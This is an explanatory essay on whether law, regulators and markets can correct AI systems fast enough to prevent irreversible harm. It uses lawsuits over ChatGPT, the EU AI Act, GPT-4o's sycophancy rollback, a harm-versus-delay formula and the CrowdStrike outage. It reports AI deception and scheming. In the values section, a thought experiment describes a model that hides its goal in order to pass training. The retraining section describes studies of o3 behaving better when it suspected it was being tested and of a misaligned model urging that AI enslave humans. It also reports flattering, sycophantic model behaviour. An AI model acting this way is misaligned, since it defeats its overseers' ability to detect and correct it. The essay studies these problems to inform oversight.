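# Whether Law and Markets Can Correct AI Systems That Act at Machine Speed

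## The claim that society can correct an AI's values

Societies correct most harmful conduct after it has happened. A court orders a manufacturer to pay the people its product injured, a regulator withdraws a licence, customers switch to competitors, and the firm changes its conduct. Many people expect the same pressures to work on artificial intelligence (AI). They expect that when a system does harm, the company behind it will be penalised and its next system will behave better. Institutional correction means any change in an AI system caused by courts, regulators, customers, investors or public reputation.

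Critics doubt this expectation for two reasons. First, AI systems can act within fractions of a second and in many copies at once, whereas a lawsuit takes years, so a system that pursues the wrong things may do something irreparable before any court hears of it. Second, outside pressure may not affect a machine's aims at all, because of the way developers make these systems.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

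A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. In the longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction was from the real text as a single number, the loss. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After trillions of words, the model predicts text well and has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

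Later stages of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. People, or other models following written guidelines, grade the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers that earned high grades more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a score at the end determines how its weights change. Developers choose the texts, tasks and grading rather than writing the model's behavior line by line, then find out how it behaves.

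Once the company deploys the model to users, its servers run many copies with the same weights, which normally stay fixed. A customer's complaint or a judge's ruling therefore doesn't by itself change the model. Somebody at the company has to retrain the model, restrict what it may do, or replace it.

### Values and behaviour

An AI system's values are what it is disposed to pursue or avoid across situations, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A test shows how it behaves in one situation, and systems with quite different values can behave the same way in that situation.

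A coding assistant might ask permission before deleting a user's files in every test its developer runs. It may do this because it wants to avoid destroying other people's work, or because asking permission earned high grades in training and it wants the grade. The tests can't distinguish these motives, because both produce the same behavior in them. The motives would lead to different behavior when the assistant works without a grader and deleting the files is the quickest way to finish the job.

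Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin* in 2022. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. One central difficulty he describes is that developers can apply a loss function to a system's visible behavior but have no general method for putting a particular inner property into the system, or for verifying that it is there. Courts and customers face the same limit, because they also see only the system's behavior and have to infer its inner properties.

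### Why false beliefs meet resistance and bad values may not

Yudkowsky also argues in his list that the world corrects beliefs but not values. Questions about the environment have roughly one right answer. A model that misremembers how a software function works will write a program that crashes, which lowers its score, and gradient descent then moves the weights towards the truth. Because the same reasoning ability serves in many fields, a correction in one tends to help in others. Values have no single right answer. Many different goals are internally consistent, and any of them will survive training if it leads to well-graded conduct in the cases that training covers. If a model has come to pursue passing the tests rather than working software, no crash or bad grade will reveal the difference as long as the two coincide.

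Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection selected our ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they passed on. The abilities it produced carried over to new surroundings, even the Moon, but the goal of passing on genes did not, as the invention of contraception shows. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this one case, though evolution differs from gradient descent in many ways.

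The argument got its best-known wording in 2023, in a discussion of Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He concluded that one part of the problem, writing down a usable function for distinguishing good outcomes from bad, had turned out easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that caring is the hard part, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning defect that makes a system worse at economics will probably make it worse at astrophysics too, while indifference to human welfare impairs neither. So developers must aim at good preferences directly, whereas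 good reasoning is a by-product of almost any demanding training.

A commenter writing as 1a3orn objected that this holds only for some ways of training, because designers choose what the loss function penalises. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalises a wrong preference as much as a factual error. The feedback also grows finer as the model improves. For example, a model that has learned never to lie can next learn the exceptions. Bensinger replied with a thought experiment in which developers want an AI that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe. The AI instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and believes that producing diamond for now is the best way to achieve it. It therefore behaves perfectly in training, and nothing selects against its goal.

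The thought experiment shows that such a system is possible, but not how often training would produce one. Yet even if 1a3orn's point is fully granted, correcting an AI's values depends on people. After deployment, crashes and failed predictions continue to expose false beliefs without requiring anyone's attention, while graders can assess conduct only where they are still looking.

### The reply from other agents

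Another participant in the thread, Thoth Hermes, accepted that dependence but used it to argue against Bensinger. The reality an AI system has to cope with includes other agents. If they know the system exists and dislike its goals enough, they may destroy it or modify it against its will. A goal that provokes them endangers the system even if nothing signals the danger to it, much as a hot stove can burn someone who feels no pain. On this view, reality does bite back against wrong preferences, and human trainers who add terms to the loss function are one of the ways it does so.

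Bensinger had also argued that agents generally prefer to keep their current preferences and would refuse a pill that replaced them with someone else's. Thoth Hermes thought most agents would take the pill if the alternative were death. He conceded that this kind of pressure secures only certain goals, and that nobody can be sure it secures all of what people call morality, especially the long-term parts.

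The reply is sound, but only under certain conditions. The other agents have to notice the bad values, which they can do only by observing the system's conduct. They also have to be strong enough to act, and to act soon enough to matter. Modification changes what a system pursues, while the threat of destruction gives it a reason to behave well where it expects detection. A sufficiently shrewd system with bad values can respond to that threat by hiding them.

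The claim that society can correct an AI's values is in effect the reply that other agents can correct them, with courts, regulators and customers in place of unnamed agents. These institutions can investigate, force a company to withdraw or retrain a model, and outlast any single dispute.

### Law in place of shared values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had given law an even larger role years earlier. He wrote *Prefer Law To Values* in October 2009, after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the larger point. People who have to emigrate, he argued, look for a country where they can earn a living, buy what they like and feel safe from theft and violence, rather than choosing one by its answers to the World Values Survey. He thought people should judge immigrants by the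 same standards, and robots too.

Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, so that both sides gain from trade and settle disputes without force. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be like pensioners in a foreign country, with few skills to sell, and will need robots to respect their property rights. He expected robots to do so if they keep the peace with humans by the same law that they use among themselves.

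Hanson made a similar argument in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had described an ideal in which AI systems have provably benign values and any systems they build provably inherit those values. Hanson thought it easier and safer to enforce contracts under which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties.

Hanson claims that good law makes an AI's values matter much less, rather than that it corrects them, because even a system that cares nothing for people will find trade a better route to its ends than theft. Within weeks, *Just whose side are you on, robo-traitor?* (2009) wished him luck with this "Kantian republic approach", presumably a reference to Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they had sense. A reader commenting under Hanson's post reasonably asked why engineers who can make robots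 value obedience to the law should not give them other good values too. Either respect for law is itself one of the system's values, which developers still have to instill, or the system obeys because it expects a penalty, in which case the approach depends on the penalty being real.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* supplies the mechanism that Hanson left out. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in any smaller conflict. An agent who wants to rob a weak minority must first persuade a majority, weighted by power, to defect at the same time, and each attempt to recruit someone risks exposure and punishment. Potential recruits also have to fear becoming the next minority to be robbed. This mechanism doesn't require empathy, so it could restrain AI systems that lack it. It fails if one agent is stronger than all the others together.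 It also weakens if there is a clear line between humans and AI systems, because everyone can then guess where the protection will stop.

The account leaves out how long the majority takes to respond. It assumes that the majority will learn of the attack and come to the victim's aid before the attacker has won.

### The speed objection

The objection from speed goes after that assumption. It has four premises:

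1. Institutional correction takes months or years.
2. AI systems can do much harm in that time.
3. Some of that harm is irreversible, meaning that no later action, payment or order can undo it.
4. Institutional correction works only after the harmful act.

The conclusion is that institutions cannot shape an AI's values in time.

Let *D* be the correction delay, the time from a harmful act until the system, or its successor, no longer does such things. Let *T* be the time from the first harmful act to the first irreversible harm. Correction comes in time only if *D* < *T*. Premise 1 makes *D* long, premises 2 and 3 allow *T* to be short, and premise 4 rules out starting correction before the first harmful act. The premises concern harm that AI systems *can* do, so they support only the conclusion that correction may come too late, and that nobody should rely on it where the harm would be permanent.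 This is somewhat weaker than the conclusion usually drawn.

Yudkowsky accepts something close to all four. In his list for MIRI, he warns that events may unfold too fast for people to react, and that humanity cannot learn from an error that kills everyone.

People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Someone who denies premise 1 will answer that courts are the slowest of the institutions, and that a company can withdraw a model on the day a large customer complains.

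In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett rejects the view behind premise 2. He expects even AI systems with bad values to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade within existing institutions, because they gain more from trade than from revolt, and he thinks humans may well benefit on balance. Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* instead forecasts that AGI able to do science and engineering will vastly outperform humans as soon as people first build it, or very soon after, which would leave it little need to trade. Advocates of automatic halts, like those that US exchanges extended to single stocks after the flash crash of May 2010, challenge premise 2 in a different way. They try to limit what a system can do during the delay rather than shorten the delay.

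A critic of premise 3 can accept that AI systems will do a good deal of damage but argue that money can compensate for nearly all of it, or that smaller failures will come first and people will learn the necessary lessons from them while *T* is still long. Yudkowsky answers that some faults may stay hidden in weaker systems and appear only in those strong enough to be dangerous.

Hanson, Thoth Hermes and anyone else who relies on threats must deny premise 4. An agent that foresees a penalty can change its conduct before it does anything, however slow the court would be. Hanson and Thoth Hermes had in mind an AI system that weighs the threat for itself. Under present law, the threat falls on the company, which would have to foresee the harm and train its model accordingly before release.

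## How a sanction reaches an AI model, and how long it takes

A premise of the speed objection is that institutional correction takes months or years. How true this is depends on who makes the correction, because courts, legislatures, customers and a company's own engineers work at very different speeds.

The longest route goes through a court and has nine steps. A system does harm. Somebody notices the harm (detection) and connects it with the system (attribution). The injured person or a public authority files a complaint. A judge or jury rules on it, and a penalty follows. The developer then decides what to do about its model, retrains or restricts it, and releases the changed version. Other routes are shorter. A customer who complains directly to the company skips the ruling, and an engineer who spots the fault can take it straight to the developer for a decision. Legislatures usually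 leave the individual harm to the courts and write a rule for later harms.

### From harm to complaint

Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have brought a series of lawsuits against its developer, OpenAI, which give some idea of how long the early steps toward a sanction take. In the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in April 2025 sued in San Francisco a little over four months later, in August. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His estate sued in December, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) shows that the boy's parents sued about six months after he died. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California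 court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit filed a year after Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in these cases are true.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, two days after her last dose of seizure medicine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her parents allege that GPT-4o, one of the models then available in ChatGPT, drew up a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams of the medicine to none in about 25 days. They sued in October. If their account is right, *T*, the time from the first harmful act to the irreversible harm, was a little under four weeks. That is extremely slow by a machine's standards, but no court or regulator came close to acting within that time.

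Attribution is easier in these cases than in many others because the conversations leave a written record. California law also bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that the chatbot caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to show that the advice caused the death. In Wan's case, the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the family's lawyers rely on the level of medicine in her blood, which they put at a fifth of the therapeutic minimum.

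Several new rules are meant to speed up detection by making developers report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the EU, developers can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment.

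These reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they can't shorten the time it takes to find out. They also require only a report, and the developer may leave the model unchanged. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, so most of the deaths in the ChatGPT lawsuits would probably fall outside it, whereas the EU code covers even a single death.

### From complaint to ruling

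The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence is that training a model on the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) uses the case as its main example of how badly the courts are keeping up. By mid-May 2026 the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, had more than 1,300 entries, and the trial court still seemed far from resolving the case. In the first months of 2026 the docket went from entry 1,082, a request for some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about the questioning of an expert. By comparison, the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes Claude, doubled to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of that year.

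In August the judge refused to let the Times and the New York Daily News amend some of their claims against Microsoft, according to *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims* (Lidgett, 2026). Both sides have argued over summary judgment, a ruling a judge can give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the judge had still not ruled at the start of November. That was more than 34 months after the complaint, and the losing side will probably appeal.

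This is slow, but not exceptionally so. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for federal civil cases in the year to June 2026, up from 28.3 months in 2021. In the Southern District of New York, where the Times's case is being heard, the median was 38.4 months. The median varies widely by district. U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which covers every circuit despite its title, lists 18.8 months for eastern Virginia, 29.9 for northern California and 73.3 for eastern California. The Soelberg estate filed its federal suit in northern California, so at the median pace a jury would hear it in mid-2028.

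Of the 355,243 civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462 ended at trial, or about four in a thousand, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. The median for all civil cases, including those that the parties settled or a judge dismissed, was 6.9 months in the year to June 2026. This median is not a reliable guide to the usual speed of an AI lawsuit, because the total includes more than 100,000 petitions from prisoners and many routine benefit claims. It can also change sharply from one year to the next. It was 22.5 months the year before, when the courts cleared a large backlog of old cases. Even so, these figures mean that the time to trial overstates how long a company usually waits before a lawsuit costs it something.

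*Bartz v. Anthropic*, another copyright case, went much faster. A group of authors sued in August 2024. The judge ruled on the main questions in June 2025, and by September Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Wilf-Townsend points out that, out of 105 copyright suits by one count, this was the only one so far in which a ruling led to major liability for an AI company, and that the judge based the ruling on piracy, not on training. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models. So even a quick ruling with a very large penalty may leave the AI system unchanged.

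The ChatGPT death cases are still at an early stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that lawyers asked in November 2025 for a single court to handle eight ChatGPT cases, five of which involved wrongful death claims, and that the request was heard at the end of January 2026. In February the San Francisco court agreed to coordinate the cases, which by then numbered twelve and included *Raine*. The Soelberg estate's federal suit got its first ruling in April 2026, about four months after filing. That ruling decided only that the suit could proceed alongside a separate state court suit on behalf of Soelberg's mother's estate.

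Product liability law applies to products and not to services, and courts have not settled which of these a chatbot is. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a similar case against Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about particular features of its design. Courts also have not settled whether the constitutional protection of speech covers a chatbot's output.

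Delay also affects what the courts eventually decide. While a case is pending, companies build businesses that assume their conduct is legal, which makes it harder for a judge to rule that it isn't. According to Wilf-Townsend, the amounts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 would together rank as the 25th largest economy in the world. He thinks a judge will now find it very difficult to rule that training on freely available text breaks copyright law, whatever the merits. In September 2026 the US Justice Department took OpenAI's side against the Times, and ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) quotes the department appealing to American prosperity and national security. That fits his prediction, although the department also made ordinary arguments about fair use.

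Legal delay can also hurt AI companies, because hospitals that can't tell what they would be liable for may avoid AI tools altogether. Judges can act quickly when they think they must. When the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a federal judge soon blocked the label with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before deciding the case. Wilf-Townsend thinks judges could speed up AI cases in general if they stopped waiting for more facts and argument. The delay is therefore partly a choice. US prosecutors made the same choice when they took almost five years to charge a trader over the flash crash of 2010.

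### Making a rule, and the pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. The name goes back to the Pacing Project, which law professor Gary Marchant ran at Arizona State University with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The project led to their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Its introduction describes regulation as addressing a snapshot of a technology that has already changed.

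The speed objection differs from the related pacing problem, in which technology changes over years while legislators are still writing the rules. The objection would apply even if AI never improved again, as long as systems could do permanent harm before anyone stopped them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, explains that US agencies write rules slowly because Congress, presidents and courts have, over the decades, added cost-benefit studies, environmental assessments, internal reviews and the near certainty of a legal challenge. Officials therefore draft each rule with a lawsuit in mind. Rules can also become outdated. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers, when few people had a computer at work. Later amendments extended it to nearly every computer on the internet, and some courts read it as covering employees who broke their employer's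 computer policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, 35 years after the Act passed.

The EU's AI Act is an example of both delays. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even the earlier of these dates is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Legislators can be quicker. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it in September 2025.

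*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislators who act early usually get the details wrong and that a bad statute is very hard to repeal. One example is bills that impose duties on any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Legislators meant to cover a handful of the largest models, but the threshold will catch many more as computing gets cheaper. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the common law, the body of general principles such as negligence that judges develop case by case. They admit that courts are slow, but consider this a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake.

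Dickinson and Frazier disagree with Wilf-Townsend about whether waiting keeps options open. They assume that a court that waits will have better information and the same freedom to decide. If Wilf-Townsend is right about the copyright cases, the court will have better information but much less freedom, because by then an industry will depend on how it rules. Dickinson and Frazier's argument is stronger for harms like defamation, where money can compensate the victim and courts can use what they learn in one case to decide the next. It barely applies to a harm so large that the first case would come too late.

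### Corrections that take days

In April 2025 OpenAI corrected a model in less than a week, without the involvement of any court, regulator or investor. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, agree with them and encourage bad ideas. Users posted examples online over the weekend. Late on Sunday the company changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday, 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

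The episode refutes premise 1 as a claim about all correction, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The fault was obvious to anyone who used the model, and a huge number of people used it. OpenAI wanted to fix the fault and could restore an older version without training anything. If the model had hidden its flattery, or shown it only to the few users who were losing touch with reality, OpenAI probably would not have corrected it that weekend.

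Customers had also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI said it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a training signal, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

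The same customers pushed the other way in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The Raines filed their suit over GPT-4o later that month. Market discipline, the pressure that customers, investors and trading partners put on a firm, is fast, but it moves a model towards what customers want, and some customers wanted the behaviour the families complained of.

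Investors have shown little sign of correcting AI developers' behaviour. Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement in the second half of 2025, and its annualised revenue rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the same six months. Investors have kept putting large sums into the industry despite the copyright suits. If they expect that much growth, they can treat a large penalty as a cost of doing business. Developers have been more willing to stop for their own reasons, and some paused training in 2026.

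Times for the individual steps run from about a day to several years:

| Step | Time taken | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | About 25 days | Wan case, as alleged; IBTimes UK |
| Detection, attribution and complaint | 4 to 12 months after the death | Five ChatGPT death suits |
| Report to an authority | 1 to 15 days after the developer finds out | Legal limits in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code |
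| First procedural ruling | About 4 months after the complaint | Soelberg case; Legal Newsline |
| Ruling on the main legal question | 10 months in one case; over 34 months and still pending in another | *Bartz v. Anthropic*; New York Times case, Rijo |
| Civil trial | Median of 33.7 months after the complaint | U.S. Courts |
| Penalty | Under 3 months from the ruling to an agreed sum | *Bartz v. Anthropic* |
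| Developer's decision | 3 days after release | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| Return to an earlier version | About 1 day | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
| Retraining | No general figure | |
| Release of a successor | 15 months | GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
| New legal duty | Over 6.5 years from proposal to application | High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act |

Nearly all the delay comes before the developer decides to act. Once it decides, it can restrict a model or restore an older one almost immediately. A lawsuit therefore works mainly by changing the developer's mind, and a developer that expects to lose may act well before the ruling. Training a replacement takes longer, and developers seldom publish how long.

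### What retraining changes

A developer that retrains its model after a complaint may change what the model values, or only how it behaves in the situation that people complained about. Experiments from 2025 suggest that either can happen. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security holes, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes recommending that AI should enslave humans. Narrow training can therefore change a model's behaviour in many situations. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in such models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's model o3 not to break rules secretly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from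 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this belief by itself made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking. None of these experiments began with a real complaint, but they show that a drop in bad answers doesn't prove that a model's values have changed.

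### When the model has already gone

Any ruling in *Raine* will concern a model that the public can no longer use in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died and two weeks after the hearing on whether to coordinate the cases. It had announced the removal in January, citing falling use. GPT-4o had been available for 21 months, about a year less than the median federal civil case takes to reach trial. OpenAI's spokesman answered the Nelson family that the version involved was no longer available, and he gave the Wan family a similar answer.

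That answer is good if the lawsuit is meant to correct a model, by changing its weights, its instructions or what it is allowed to do, or by withdrawing it. Damages instead correct an act, by compensating for a particular harm as far as money can, and the Raines' claim for them doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o is still running. A court can also try to correct the developer, so that it trains, tests and releases later models differently. Correcting the developer matters most for the speed objection, because retiring a model doesn't end the delay if its successor has the same fault.

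A quick correction can leave a fault in place, as OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic update did in April 2025. The Raines' son had died two weeks before the update came out, and OpenAI went back to the version that had been running when he died. The rollback therefore removed the new flattery but none of the behaviour in his parents' complaint.

The Habib case raises the same doubt about GPT-4o's retirement. According to the family, ChatGPT discussed suicide with Mathias on 30 March 2026 and helped him schedule a social media post on the night he died, 22 April. GPT-4o had left the consumer app by then, so he was presumably talking to a later model. If the allegations are true, replacing GPT-4o did not eliminate the problem. One case can't show how common the problem still is, and OpenAI says it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

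Several of the families have asked for changes that would outlast any single model. Nelson's parents want the court to halt the introduction of ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users upload their medical records. The Habibs want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. Wan's lawyers focus on OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users cannot override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule and should have written one about prescriptions.

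OpenAI could make that change without waiting for the court, and it would affect every later model OpenAI trained on the rulebook. If OpenAI refuses, a court order would bind it but not its competitors, who would have to follow the same rule only if higher courts made it a precedent. National Law Review expects the basic questions in these cases to reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade. If models continue to last about as long as GPT-4o did, the systems in these cases will be at least one generation out of date when those courts rule.

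## Machine speed, parallel copies and the cost of delay

A court's delay does little damage if the AI system it is judging does little in the meantime. Premise 2 of the speed objection is that AI systems can do much harm before they are corrected. Whether they can depends on several different quantities that people tend to call "speed".

### Four kinds of speed

Whether a person can stop an action depends on how long it takes. On electronic stock exchanges, trading programs act too fast for anyone to stop a single action. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, puts the human response time at about one second, whereas trading programs receive information and act on it within millionths of a second. Some price crashes on these exchanges are over in less than a second.

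AI agents (language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks) work more slowly because the model has to write out each step. Still, some AI-assisted activity is too fast for people to supervise. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites an industry report of an AI-assisted intrusion that spread within a computer network in 27 seconds. Someone monitoring the network might have seen the alert, but would hardly have had time to understand it and cut off access.

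How much an AI system does before anyone intervenes depends on how often each copy acts and how many copies are running. A group of copies can reach machine speed even if each copy is slow. A person can easily follow one copy that acts once a minute, but a thousand such copies take about 17 actions a second. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each action, the company would need 167 reviewers working at any moment.

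How quickly capability improves from one model to the next matters over months, not seconds. A more capable successor may make fewer mistakes, but it can also complete harmful tasks that its predecessor would have failed at, and customers may trust it with more. When models improve quickly, the risks therefore change while a court is still considering the old model.

### How much harm fits into the delay

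A simple formula gives the expected number of irreversible harms before correction:

*H* = *N* × *r* × *q* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of copies, *r* the number of actions each copy takes per hour, *q* the chance that an action causes irreversible harm, and *D* the correction delay in hours. If 1,000 copies each act 60 times an hour and one action in a million does irreversible harm, the copies take 60,000 actions an hour and *H* grows by 0.06 with each hour of delay.

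| Correction delay | Expected irreversible harms | Chance of at least one, if harms are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.06 | 6% |
| 3 days | 4.3 | 99% |
| 30 days | 43 | Almost 100% |
| 2 years | 1,050 | Almost 100% |

In this example, the expected number of harms reaches one in less than 17 hours, so even the three days that OpenAI took to act on the flattering GPT-4o update would be too long.

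The four quantities multiply, so halving the number of copies reduces the expected harm as much as halving the delay. A developer can't make courts faster, but it can release a model to fewer users at first or limit how often the model acts. The time a single action takes doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects *q*, because fewer mistakes become irreversible if a person has time to catch them.

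A developer could also try to make *q* so small that the delay hardly matters. To keep the expected number of harmful actions below one over two years, *q* would have to be less than about one in a billion. Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate, because even if every test action were harmless, the developer would need about three billion of them, all typical of real use, to be 95% confident.

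The value of one in a million is only an example. Nobody has measured *q* for irreversible harm in general, and it must differ greatly between a system that drafts emails and one that controls pumps in a chemical plant. The formula also counts every harm equally, whatever its size. For a harm that could happen only once, such as the death of everyone, the chance that it happens matters more than the expected number of occurrences.

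### Faults that every copy shares

The chances in the table's last column are correct only if the copies fail independently. Copies of one model often fail together because they have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of failing badly on any given day. On average, one copy fails per day. If the copies fail independently, most days have two failures or fewer, and six or more copies fail on the same day only about once every four and a half years. If they instead share a fault that a single event triggers in all of them, no copies fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. The average is still one failure per day, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number of failures typically is from the average, rises from 1 to about 32.

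Most real cases lie between independent failures and a fully shared fault, because copies receive different inputs. The correlation between failures, ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. For *N* copies, correlation multiplies the variance, the square of the standard deviation, by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. With 1,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

Harm is harder to cope with when many systems fail at once, since a hospital that can manage one failed system a day may not manage a thousand together. Simultaneous failures also leave courts and regulators no early cases to learn from. A shared fault that is triggered at different times in different copies is less dangerous in this respect, because the first failure provides information about every other copy.

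At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update was a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automatic check should have rejected the file, but a bug let it through. When Falcon loaded the file, Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

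By then the file had affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is roughly 109,000 for every minute the update was available. The case shows how much damage one shared fault can do before even a very quick correction. It is not evidence about an AI's values, because Falcon was not pursuing bad aims and the faulty part was separate from its AI models.

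Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that already had it were stuck in a restart loop. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled 7,000 flights. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The correction delay was therefore 78 minutes for the fault and about ten days for most of its effects.

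CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first on its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. It skipped those stages for these small files because it used them to respond quickly to new threats. Five days after the outage, it promised to send them to a small group of machines first and widen the release gradually. This keeps *N* in the formula small during the hours when a fault is most likely to appear.

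Investors also reacted within days. CrowdStrike's share price fell by 32% over the next 11 days, according to Newsmax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The courts took much longer and have so far imposed little. A federal judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* notes that the plaintiffs did not appeal. According to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to April 2026 (CrowdStrike, 2026), an appeal court in May upheld the dismissal of a suit by airline passengers, and Delta's suit was still at the evidence-gathering stage.

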